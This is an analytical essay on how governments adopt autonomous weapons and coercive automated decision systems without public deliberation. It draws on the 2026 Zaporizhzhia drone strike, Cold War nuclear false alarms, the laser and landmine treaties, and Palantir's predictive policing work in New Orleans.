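# Deliberation and Safeguards in the Adoption of Lethal and Coercive Automated Decision Systems

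## What these systems are and what adequate deliberation means

Governments use automated decision systems to pick targets in war, raise debts against welfare claimants, score defendants and identify suspects. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or target, or produces a score or recommendation that an official acts on. Many of these systems are used in coercive decisions, in which the state imposes something on a person against their will, such as detention, a debt, a search or the loss of a benefit. Some are used in decisions to kill. Critics argue that governments adopt these systems before the public has had a real chance to decide on them and before the safeguards work. Others reply that elected governments have the authority to choose their tools and that existing law already limits how they may use them.

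On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front line, and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* relays a New York Times reconstruction based on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. Operators had sent the drone to that station, but onboard software chose the target on the final approach, reportedly propane tanks of the kind its makers had trained it to recognise. The drone failed to get round a neighbouring building and exploded there.

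That account comes from one side in the war, and part of it is inference. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that the lack of remote-control antennas proves little by itself, because a drone without them might be flying a preset route. An unencrypted computing module with terrain images and code for the objects to attack is better evidence, but The Insider reports that the modules it describes were in other Russian drones. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold. As late as November 2026, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that humans were still steering the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza by remote control.

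A welfare agency might use a program that compares the income a claimant reported with the income another department has on file, treats the difference as an overpayment and posts a letter demanding the money. Nobody at the agency has to open the claimant's file before the letter goes out.

The drone and the debt-letter program have little in common as machines, but the state's force stands behind both, in the letter's case through collectors and courts. Both also apply the same rule to every case at scale, so even a low error rate can produce many false positives, meaning people or objects wrongly flagged. The person affected may never learn the reason for the decision. Even the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when or where, according to the Turkish outlet A News. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) traces the opacity of modern software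 to models too complex for people to follow and owners who keep the workings secret. The debt program may have neither problem, but if its letter gives no reasons, the claimant still doesn't know why it was sent.

### How much force, and how much of the decision

Two scales allow comparison between systems as different as these: how much force a system carries, and how much of the decision it takes.

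Canada has a worked model for measuring force. Before using an automated decision system, federal departments must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a structured written estimate of whom the system may harm and what protections it needs. Its 65 risk questions cover rights, health, economic interests, how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The answers yield at most 169 points, and the percentage of that maximum determines which of four levels the system falls into, from little or no impact to very high impact.

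Those questions are useful for assessing force, but the total score combines them with others. Impact accounts for 52 points and the type of decision for 8, while questions about data account for 55. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and decision type, and no points elsewhere, would score 60, or about 36 per cent, which puts it on the second level, "moderate". A department that earns 80 per cent of the available mitigation points also has its risk score reduced by 15 per cent. That may suit a department managing a project, but it is misleading for comparing force, because careful software testing does not make a week in a cell less severe.

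A simpler scale is based on what the state imposes and whether the state can undo it. The scale starts with a demand for documents, followed by a debt or a stopped benefit, a search, detention and death. These levels overlap, since a family that loses its income for a year may suffer more than someone the police hold overnight.

It is harder to define how much of the decision the system makes. A decision support system recommends or ranks options while a human formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, though Blanchard notes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that states have not yet fully agreed on a definition. Between these extremes, a "human in the loop" must approve each action, and a "human on the loop" watches the system act and can intervene.

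The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) applies these categories to a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a zone. Its commander can switch it off, which suggests a human on the loop. The entry still counts the gun as an autonomous weapon because, once switched on, it both selects and engages its targets, but it acknowledges that the distinction is a matter of degree. The off switch may be of little practical use, because such systems often operate where a person cannot watch and react in time.

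The July drone raises the same difficulty. Rzeczpospolita explains that in many earlier designs the operator marked the target and software steered only the last stretch. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators reportedly chose the station and the software chose what to hit there. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, calls the drone "fully" autonomous. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thinks it is too early to talk of fully autonomous weapons, since an operator may still have to guide a drone to the area before it starts searching. Much of this disagreement is about the word "fully". It is more useful to ask how large an area the human leaves to the software, from a petrol station to a city district, and how broad a class of objects.

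In civilian administration, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* distinguishes full automation, where the system decides alone, from partial automation, where an officer sees a score, recommendation or summary from the system. The directive sensibly covers both, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different judgement, can increase the software's influence on a decision even when the code stays the same. More awkwardly, the directive excludes the armed forces and national security systems, as well as programs that only automate calculations or apply straightforward legal criteria. A debt program that matches records for an officer would be covered, while one that only subtracts one figure from another might not be, even if both sent identical letters.

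On these scales, a risk score that a judge reads before sentencing involves heavy force but has a small formal share of the decision. The debt letter involves less force, but the software makes nearly all of the decision. A target list that an officer approves involves as much force as the July drone, but the officer formally decides. Whether the officer really decides is a question of meaningful human control, a disputed standard that requires a human to have enough information, time and authority for the decision to be truly theirs.

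### Five conditions for adequate deliberation

A prior public decision is an open decision that a body takes before anyone uses the system, where that body answers to the public and has the power to refuse. Deliberation is adequate when it meets five conditions:

1. It comes before commitment, meaning before the contracts, staff cuts or deployments that make withdrawal expensive.
2. It is public.
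3. Evidence on errors informs it, including who bears them.
4. The people whom the system will affect get a hearing.
5. The deciding body can say no.

A close published model of adequate deliberation is the two-stage procedure proposed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), which reviews 41 policy documents. In the first stage, an agency must justify in writing that software belongs in the decision at all. Green would rule out some uses however accurate the software is. For the rest, the answer depends on how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is given the stakes. A trustworthy algorithm may handle most of a decision that needs little discretion, but an untrustworthy one should have no part in a decision that needs a lot. In mixed cases, people keep the decision unless research shows that the software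 improves it. If officials are to supervise the software, the agency must also test that supervision, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners, and must plan to monitor the officials afterwards.

The second stage is publication and approval. Green's local example is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to report to the City Council on the uses, impacts and governance of a surveillance technology before using it. The council discusses the report at an open meeting, then approves or rejects the proposal. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests notice-and-comment, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and must justify its final text in light of them. This procedure does well on publicity and hearing but is weaker on refusal, because the agency that wants the system also makes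 the decision, though a court or the legislature may still overturn it. None of the policies Green reviewed in 2021 required tests of how people and software work together before deployment, or public approval of the decision to adopt.

Each of the five conditions has its critics. Timing is difficult because commitment rarely happens on one day. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, report the complaint that public engagement stays marginal while the key commitments are made elsewhere, often earlier. The Government of Canada, for example, treats a pilot as real use once its outputs contribute to decisions about actual clients. That is a reasonable choice for the latest deadline, though money and reputations may be at stake well before it. Governments at war can also object to the delay. UNN describes jamming as a main driver of autonomy in Ukraine, since a drone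 that loses its link to the operator needs software to continue. An army that is already losing drones has a case for not waiting for hearings.

Publicity conflicts with secrecy in policing and defence. Canada partly resolves this by exempting national security systems but advising departments to follow every requirement they can without harming security. It also says they can publish an assessment in some cases. Secrecy about a system's technical details is easier to defend than secrecy about its existence, purpose or error rate.

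Nobody has settled how much evidence is enough, and demanding complete knowledge would block everything. Hearing the people affected is also difficult. Genus and Stirling note a tendency to favour events to which officials invite the public, and these can reinforce a political choice already made. This condition is even harder to meet in war, because the civilians whom a weapon may kill usually live in another country and have no vote or seat in the state that adopts it. International law, humanitarian organisations and other states can represent their interests, but only weakly.

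The widest dispute is over the power to refuse. On one view, elected executives and existing law already supply the legitimacy needed. Voters choose a government, a legislature funds it, statutes limit it and courts review it, so an agency does not need a separate vote for each system it buys, just as it does not need one for a filing system. Some scholarship supports parts of this view. Abiri cites Sunstein and Vermeule on how modern administrative law already embodies commitments to reasons, participation and review, and Coglianese and Lehr on the conditions under which machine learning can remain compatible with those commitments. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) regard the state as the only current institution that can draw on a democratic mandate, constitutional accountability and legal continuity together. They add that declining to use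 a capable system can also fail the public. A News reports that some governments take a similar position on weapons, holding that existing humanitarian law is adequate.

However, automation can bypass the procedures on which this legitimacy depends. Abiri summarises work by Calo and Citron on agencies whose tools produced sanctions without comprehensible reasons, changed the rules through model updates without inviting comment, and left courts too thin a record to review. A general mandate therefore confers the most legitimacy where a statute authorises the specific use, the agency gives reasons and a court can test them. It confers much less where officials stretch an old power to cover a new system without telling anyone. Approval by an elected council or a parliamentary committee with a veto would satisfy the five conditions, which do not require a referendum or a vote on every minor tool.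 The burden should rise with the force a system carries. A minister who proposes a system and approves it alone does not meet the conditions, even if democratically elected, because nobody else had the power to refuse it.

### Deliberation and safeguards

Deliberation concerns who chose a system and how. A safeguard is anything that prevents, catches or repairs a wrong result, such as a test, a human approver, an appeal or a weapons review. In a weapons review, a state checks whether its forces can use a new weapon within the law of war before they use it. Neither deliberation nor safeguards guarantee the other. A parliament can hold open hearings, read the error figures and still vote for a system that ruins innocent people, perhaps because those people are unpopular, and a ministry can build a carefully tested system with a generous appeal process without consulting anyone.

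Abiri argues the second case. Social media greatly widened access to speech, yet people still asked what right a few companies had to set the rules. He concludes that good performance does not confer legitimacy, which he defines in the sociological sense as the belief among those subject to power that its exercise is rightful. This is a looser standard than deliberation, since people may accept a system that nobody debated. Engin and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the ability to govern and the legitimacy to do so. They call ability alone "authoritarian efficiency" and legitimacy alone "institutional impotence". Their "ability" includes the power to inspect, contest and correct a system, so it covers most safeguards and much else.

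Safeguards can also hinder deliberation about whether to adopt a system. Green gives the example of the Austrian Public Employment Service, which uses an algorithm to inform decisions about help for job seekers. The agency praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when the public raised concerns, it described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that a human must review. Green thinks better human review would make it harder for critics to argue that an agency should not use a tool at all. It would be odd to leave reviewers ineffective for that reason, but a promise of human review does not settle whether an agency should adopt a tool.

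### Collingridge's dilemma

The demand for a decision before commitment runs into a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing what they are and being able to change the technology, and these conditions rarely occur together. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his summary of the first half of the dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

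Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the car's design and use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see these problems, other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too. The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that control also becomes harder for a political reason, because groups with an interest in the technology's survival form around it and obstruct control.

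Collingridge advised choosing corrigible technologies rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve this problem. A technology is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage and costs little to undo. He also advised keeping alternatives open, for instance by building many small units instead of a few very large ones.

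Croy accepts the value of corrigibility but finds a flaw in the argument. Corrigibility costs money, and if nobody can predict a new technology's effects, nobody can say how much to spend on it. When a problem is urgent, a less flexible course may be more reasonable. He also doubts that ignorance is ever that complete. An electric car in 1990 was new, yet people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could forecast those of the car in 1908. He thinks most technologies fall somewhere between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that the practical task is to find out how much people can predict in each case.

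Coercive software mostly lies in that middle ground. Before sending the first debt letter, an agency can test its program on old cases whose correct outcomes it knows and count the mistakes. It cannot as easily measure how staff will rely on the program after three years, or predict which other department will ask to use it. Corrigibility depends on the force involved. The agency can refund a wrong debt if someone finds the error and the claimant can still be paid. An army that withdraws a weapon after a mistaken strike corrects its policy but cannot reverse the deaths, so the decision before first use matters much more for lethal systems.

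## Lessons drawn from 1914, nuclear alarms, landmines and blinding lasers

When there is little evidence about a new weapon, people argue from older ones. Critics who fear that machines will hurry governments into disaster cite the railway timetables of 1914 and the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons cite the bans on blinding lasers and landmines. The 1914 comparison is the weakest, because historians dispute whether the timetables hurried governments into war.

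### Railway timetables in 1914

In July 1914 each continental power had a plan to mobilise, which meant calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier by rail. On 28 July Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, which it blamed for the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Russia mobilised to support Serbia, and Germany responded by mobilising and declaring war on Russia on 1 August. Because the German plan began with an attack on France through Belgium, the war spread from the Balkans to western Europe within days.

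In *War by Timetable*, the British historian A. J. P. Taylor (1969) described the First World War as "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". He argued that the generals' plans depended so heavily on speed that once one army moved, the others had to follow, and politicians lost the power to stop. Taylor drew a "contemporary moral" for the nuclear age, since the deterrent of 1914 had failed to deter. Critics of military automation make a similar argument about software. They say that officers write rules in peacetime that reward whoever acts first, so by the time a crisis comes, politicians have already given up the decision.

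Marc Trachtenberg, an American scholar of international politics, doubts that the timetables overwhelmed anyone, and *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives his two reasons. The first is that the timetables could have crushed a settlement only if somebody had been working on one. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, tried at the last minute, but the continental governments gave remarkably little thought to terms. Neither Russia nor France worked out how Austria-Hungary might punish Serbia without destroying its independence, and Germany showed no real interest in a political solution until the very end. His second reason, a theoretical one, is that military steps such as mobilisation were also a form of bargaining, because the danger of war was what might make the other side give way. Trachtenberg thinks the Russians and the French were duplicitous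 about the Russian moves, and he takes this as a sign that they knew what they were risking.

His critics in the same forum are even further from Taylor. Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia because it wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong, and he regards the long debate over who mobilised first as a distraction. Stephen Schuker also holds that the German elite looked for an excuse to strike. All three attribute the decision to people, though they disagree about who was to blame. The plans were also less fixed than the railway story requires. *War Planning* describes planning before 1914 as continuous and often disorderly, with anxious and poorly informed officials reversing themselves at the last minute and sometimes improvising major changes.

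Taylor is partly right. The German plan did begin with an attack on France, whatever the quarrel was about, and it did put Germany at a disadvantage if it delayed. But the problem lay in German leaders' decision to accept that plan years earlier, and this part of the comparison applies to software. The comparison is poor on speed. In 1914 monarchs had days to exchange telegrams, whereas an air-defence system may act in seconds. But an operator can switch off a program much faster than a general staff could turn round an army of millions.

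### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The nuclear cases are better documented. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, ran a computer network that sent warnings to other command posts. These included Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command centre.

On 9 November 1979, software that NORAD used to test its computers by simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning displays. Screens at SAC and the Pentagon showed the simulated attack at the same moment. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, adds that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Six minutes later, after satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles,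 the leaders decided against retaliation. The officers had some reason for doubt from the start because tension with Moscow was low and the radar sites reported no attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

Retellings usually blame a technician who loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, since nobody could explain how the test software had reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that they could not replicate the exact failure. The most dramatic part of the story is the least certain. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, heard of 250 missiles and then 2,200, and was a minute from calling Carter when his assistant William Odom rang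 to say the alarm was false. Gates did not witness this but heard it from Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes an early-morning call to Odom himself about a much smaller alarm, a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon, so someone may have confused the two alarms.

Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, described the next alarms in a secret memo, the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May 1980 SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted on it. The alarm on 3 June lasted much longer. SAC's screen showed two missiles, then 200, while the other command centres saw none. In under two minutes SAC ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, a precaution it took even on ambiguous data so that the bombers would survive a real attack. Six minutes after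 the first display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. At twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and the senior duty officer called a conference of the command centres. The screen soon showed 220, all of which had supposedly landed already.

The officers then raised the conference to a higher level, which led Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. NORAD's radars and satellites had detected nothing, so it reported that there was no attack. The conference ended thirty-two minutes after the first display, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

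The fault was in a NORAD minicomputer that prepared warning data for the other command centres. When there were no missiles to report, it should have sent a row of zeros, but it had begun to replace some of them with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false figures. After 3 June, engineers changed the program to catch the error, but it recurred on 6 June and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the display, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. NORAD then moved to a backup computer with different hardware and software. The Pentagon traced the fault to a 46-cent chip, although Brown told Carter that engineers could not make it fail again in tests.

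Brown told Carter that another malfunction might someday produce another false alert, but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, is less confident, as the National Security Archive recounts. He thinks officers might have been nervous enough to launch the bombers if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the alarm, or if relations had been worse. He also thinks that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let the organisation avoid examining its own design. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, was concerned that the older requirement to confirm an attack grew weaker once the war plans included an option to launch while under attack.

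Both readings fit the record. Brown is right that people stopped these alarms, and the memo shows why they could. The duty officers could compare the computer's totals with separate radar and satellite signals on the same boards. They had half an hour on 3 June and the authority to end the alert. SAC could also reverse the steps it took before anyone had assessed the alarm, since crews could shut down their engines. An official who receives a single risk score, with no independent evidence beside it and forty more cases to clear that morning, has none of these advantages. The human intervention in 1980 is therefore weak support for relying on that kind of human check.

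In his memo, Brown promised brutal honesty inside the government, but then wrote that "we must pursue our fixes with a minimum of publicity". Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already protested to Carter in secret after press reports of the 1979 alarm, and Brown did not want the Soviet Union to lose confidence in American control. That was a serious reason for discretion, but the secrecy left the public to judge the system's reliability from partial reports. The alarm of 28 May stayed out of the public record until the Archive published documents about it in 2012.

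### Petrov's decision in 1983

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the ground station for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the false readings. Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and no radar had confirmed these five. He called his superiors and told them the alarm was false.

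Several headquarters stood between Petrov and any launch. The popular version of his story is that he saved the world, and people who tell it usually conclude that a human must always stand between the sensor and the weapon. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov*, a hostile Russian account published by the PIR Center in 2020, argues that he could not have started a war if he had tried. It cites a retired general, Vasily Lata, as saying that the satellites were still on trial and not yet connected to the system for controlling a response. Petrov's duty was to report the signal to a higher centre, which would check it against other sensors before informing the supreme commander and the minister of defence. The account is polemical, but its point about the chain of command is sound. It also notes that Petrov's story changed. In some interviews he credited the monitor operators with helping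 him decide, and in others he said that he was forbidden to use their reports.

It is harder to say what those headquarters would have done. For much of the Cold War, Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, in which case a satellite alarm alone would not have triggered a launch. But in an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, said that the aim was to launch as soon as sensors detected American launches, and that his side had achieved it. He added that nobody considered an attack confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first impact.

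Petrov was right, and he was brave, since he could not know what his superiors would do if he gave a wrong answer. But he was the first of several checks, and he was judging a sensor's warning, not refusing an order to fire. Another veteran, General Andrian Danilevich, told Hines and colleagues that planners distrusted immediate launch because flocks of geese, among other things, caused false warnings, and that they responded with a procedure involving several people. His account is a better guide to designing a safeguard than the Petrov legend because such a procedure does not depend on having the right officer on shift.

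### Perimeter

Petrov's story became an argument for human judgement, but the Soviet Union was building a system that relied less on it. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993) revealed in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the launches were a test of a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the Soviet leadership. The system was called Perimeter but is better known as the Dead Hand.

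In a crisis, officers would switch on Perimeter, which would monitor Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions. If it found any, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, it would test its communication links to the General Staff. If a link still worked and probably 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down, on the assumption that living officials could still order a launch. If the links were dead, it would transfer launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. If that person decided to launch, command rockets would take off and transmit launch orders to the missiles still in their silos.

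Sources disagree on whether that last person existed. Blair's 1993 article described warheads that would launch automatically once the top commanders were dead. In December 1992 Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command rockets without anyone pushing a button, though the system stayed off until a crisis. Four days later Danilevich confirmed that the command rockets existed but said that his side had rejected full automation because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. Hoffman agrees in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, writing that Soviet leaders had second thoughts about full automation and left the choice to three surviving duty officers. On balance, the accounts suggest that a human would have made the final decision, but only the Russian government could settle the question, by opening its files.

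*The New Fire*, by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, excerpted in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, treats Perimeter as a sign of how attractive automation becomes when officials believe they need speed. Two Soviet veterans, Valery Yarynich and an official named Zheleznyakov, gave almost the opposite explanation in a *Wired* report quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. They said that the builders wanted to restrain their own side. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain has less reason to fire early on a doubtful warning. Perimeter could serve this purpose while secret because the leaders it was meant to calm knew about it.

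Elsewhere in his interview, Danilevich lends some support to their logic. In the 1960s, he recalled, Soviet crews needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and attach its warhead. A force that slow could not retaliate, so the strategy was to fire first and fire as much as possible. When missiles with internal fuel tanks cut the time to a minute or two, waiting became possible. Faster machines had given the leaders more time to think, which is evidence against the claim that speed always displaces human judgement.

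Perimeter is not a model for other automated systems. Blair disliked how few people would hold the launch orders. The officers in the bunker would have been humans in the loop with full authority, but with their superiors dead or silent, they would have had little to go on except the machine's inference that the country had been destroyed. Perimeter was also a last resort that stayed off in normal times, while a targeting or debt program may run every day.

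### Human control of nuclear launch since 2024

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month Congress made it policy, in the annual US defence authorisation act, that the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a person must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use the weapons.

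The Lima statement was a sentence in the accounts of a summit. It created no legal duty, provided for no inspections, and did not define "control". Biden left office two months later, so its force has since depended on whether his successor and Xi choose to stand by it. The American statute is more durable because it stays in force even if a president never reaffirms it, but it only declares a policy and sets no penalty.

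Both texts concentrate on the decision to use the weapons. The faults of 1979, 1980 and 1983 arose before that stage, in the warning systems that leaders rely on to know whether an attack is under way. A president who keeps sole control of the launch order may still have only a few minutes to act on a warning that software has assembled, and neither text directly addresses how far software may shape that warning.

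### Two treaties, one early and one late

In October 1995 states set a more encouraging precedent for arms control by adopting a protocol on blinding lasers under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Members may not use or transfer laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, even if the weapons have other combat functions. In its June 2026 paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) draws the lesson that early action works. It argues that states adopted the protocol before the weapons had spread, and that they "can and must" do the same for autonomous weapons.

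However, the protocol required little of armies. They gave up one cruel use of lasers but kept lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and disabling optical sensors, and the protocol does not prohibit these from incidentally blinding someone during a legitimate attack. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons might ban one narrow type, such as weapons that use facial recognition to hunt people, but it would not limit target-selection software, which armies want for many purposes.

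The ICRC's comparison with blinding lasers is also weak on timing, because the same paper describes autonomous weapons as already here and spreading fast. It may be too late for the kind of early ban that was easy to agree for lasers. States have not used the time that remains, agreeing only to two more years of expert talks at the convention's review conference in November 2026, as A News reports.

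Many states agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines only after armies had laid them for decades, and the mines went on killing and maiming farmers and children long after the soldiers had left. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty followed a campaign that brought survivors before governments. Its members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines and must destroy those they hold. Mines closely resemble autonomous weapons in one way, because nobody chooses the individual victim after a soldier lays a mine. The ICRC counts the treaty among the successes that show states can ban an unacceptable weapon, and the treaty also shows that they can do so when the weapon is already in wide use.

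The landmine treaty also shows how a ban can weaken. The United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, several of Russia's neighbours decided they might need mines to slow an attack. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced it was suspending the treaty. Most members have stayed, but mines had suddenly become more militarily valuable to those that left.

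The table compares the two bans with automatic nuclear launch and with autonomous weapons.

| Case | Military value of what states give up | Ease of verification | Visible victims | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Small, since other lasers stay legal | Hard, because the rule depends on what designers intended | Almost none | Ban before wide use |
| Anti-personnel mines | Modest in peacetime, large for a state that fears invasion | Fairly easy, since inspectors can count stockpiles and find mines in the ground | Very many, mostly civilians | Ban after decades of harm |
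| Automatic nuclear launch | Disputed; some see insurance against a strike on the leadership | Very hard, because states hide their command systems | None | Statement four decades after Perimeter's test |
| Autonomous weapons | Large, especially where jamming cuts the link to an operator | Very hard, because the same drone can carry different software | Few that anyone can firmly attribute | No dedicated treaty, and use has begun |

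Autonomous weapons are harder to ban than landmines or blinding lasers on every measure compared here. They have high military value, as mines do on a threatened border, but lack the long record of identifiable victims that moved governments to ban mines in 1997. Compliance would also be harder to verify than under either treaty. The wreckage of the Zaporizhzhia drone did not establish what had chosen its target, and an inspector counting drones in a warehouse would learn even less.

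The laser case suggests that easy verification is not essential, since states agreed to a rule that is difficult to police. The weapons' low military value more likely explains the agreement, because few armies had much reason to cheat. But the two treaties differ in all four columns, and two cases are too few to establish which difference mattered. The laser ban could be due to early action, as a campaigner might argue, or to the weapons' low military value, as a sceptic might.

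### The cases that nobody counts

These comparisons also share a selection problem. People remember near-misses and triumphs, and forget systems that governments adopted without incident. To learn whether automation makes disaster more likely, a researcher would need to count the automated systems that failed and those that did not, then do the same for people doing the job without automation. The famous stories mostly supply the first of these four counts. They also make human checks look more reliable than they are, because they leave out cases where those checks failed, such as when air-defence crews trusted a machine and shot down friendly aircraft.

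Even the near-misses are weaker evidence for human judgement as a safeguard than they seem. Suppose that the five alarms described above, from November 1979 to September 1983, were equal tests of that judgement, which is generous, since one of them lasted six seconds. People passed all five. But if they had a 45 per cent chance of failing each test, they would still pass five in a row about one time in twenty. The record is therefore consistent with either a reliable safeguard or a very unreliable one.

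Secrecy also distorts the sample. Governments hide embarrassing failures, so the true number of alarms is probably higher than the public one. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote after the 1979 incident that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and complained of complacency, according to the National Security Archive. Frequent alerts could mean that the danger was greater than the public knew, or that officers had a lot of practice in dismissing false alarms. Brown worried that repeated false warnings might lead somebody to ignore a real one.

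The treaty examples suffer from the same bias, because a list of successful bans leaves out the attempts that failed. In 1899 governments agreed at The Hague to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. This was the kind of early action campaigners now recommend, taken before military aircraft existed. Several great powers declined to renew the ban in 1907, and within a decade they were bombing one another's cities because aircraft had become too useful to give up.

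An analogy can be useful even when its history is wrong. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls Barbara Tuchman's account of the inflexible timetables of 1914 mistaken, but considers it of great value during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when American leaders had reason to fear a war that nobody wanted. Much depended on which precedent they chose. Jervis and colleagues recall that holding firm was the better course in 1940, when Winston Churchill refused to consider negotiating with Germany after the fall of France. Officials who think of 1914 will tend to slow down, while those who think of 1940 will tend to press on, but neither precedent shows how often a particular targeting system is wrong.

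## How systems are adopted without a public decision

An elected body usually gets its chance to refuse a new system when it votes on a budget, approves a contract or passes a law. Officials can avoid all three, often without breaking any rule. They may accept a system as a gift or buy it outside the normal budget, keep it secret, find a new use for something they already have, act in an emergency, or hurry because a rival might adopt it first. Most cases combine several of these routes, and there have been examples of four in New Orleans since 2012.

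### Gifts and off-budget purchases

On 23 February 2012 Mitch Landrieu, then mayor of New Orleans, signed an agreement that gave the city free use of software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company that started with money from the CIA's venture capital firm. Type Investigations (2018) traced the idea to James Carville, a Democratic strategist and paid adviser to Palantir. New Orleans had one of the highest murder rates in the country, and Carville said he acted because young people were shooting each other.

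When a police analyst entered a nickname, phone number or partial number plate, the software looked for connections across the city's records. These covered gangs, ballistics, parole, jail phone calls and every police case on file, as well as social media posts. They also included the cards on which officers noted their encounters with residents, even when no arrest followed. Officers filled in more than 70,000 of those cards in 2011 and 2012. The city traced the associates of everyone shot between 2011 and 2013 to draw up a list of about 3,900 people it considered most likely to be involved in gun violence.

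Police used the list to choose people for CeaseFire, a scheme that offered training and job placements to people under court supervision and threatened them with full prosecution if they reoffended. Between October 2012 and March 2017, 308 people attended its meetings. Of these, 32 found work through referrals, seven finished vocational training, and 50 were later detained. Prosecutors indicted 83 alleged gang members in 16 months. Murders fell for about two years, but the decline did not last. Nicholas Corsaro, a criminologist who evaluated the scheme, found no statistically significant fall in the targeted neighbourhoods that coincided with its start, though such a study could miss a modest effect.

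Because the software was free, it did not appear in a budget or go through a public tender, so the council had nothing to vote on. Under the city's "strong mayor" system, the council did not approve police contracts anyway. Jason Williams, then the council's president, said he had never heard of Palantir's work for the police, and neither had the chair of the criminal justice committee. Several defence lawyers said the same, although prosecutors would normally have to show them any such analysis the police used in an investigation.

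The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) pointed out that Palantir and city officials had occasionally mentioned the programme in public, and that an ACLU staff member had heard a talk about it at a conference. But the talks that reporters found left out the forecasts about individuals, and no rule required anyone to submit the deal to the council.

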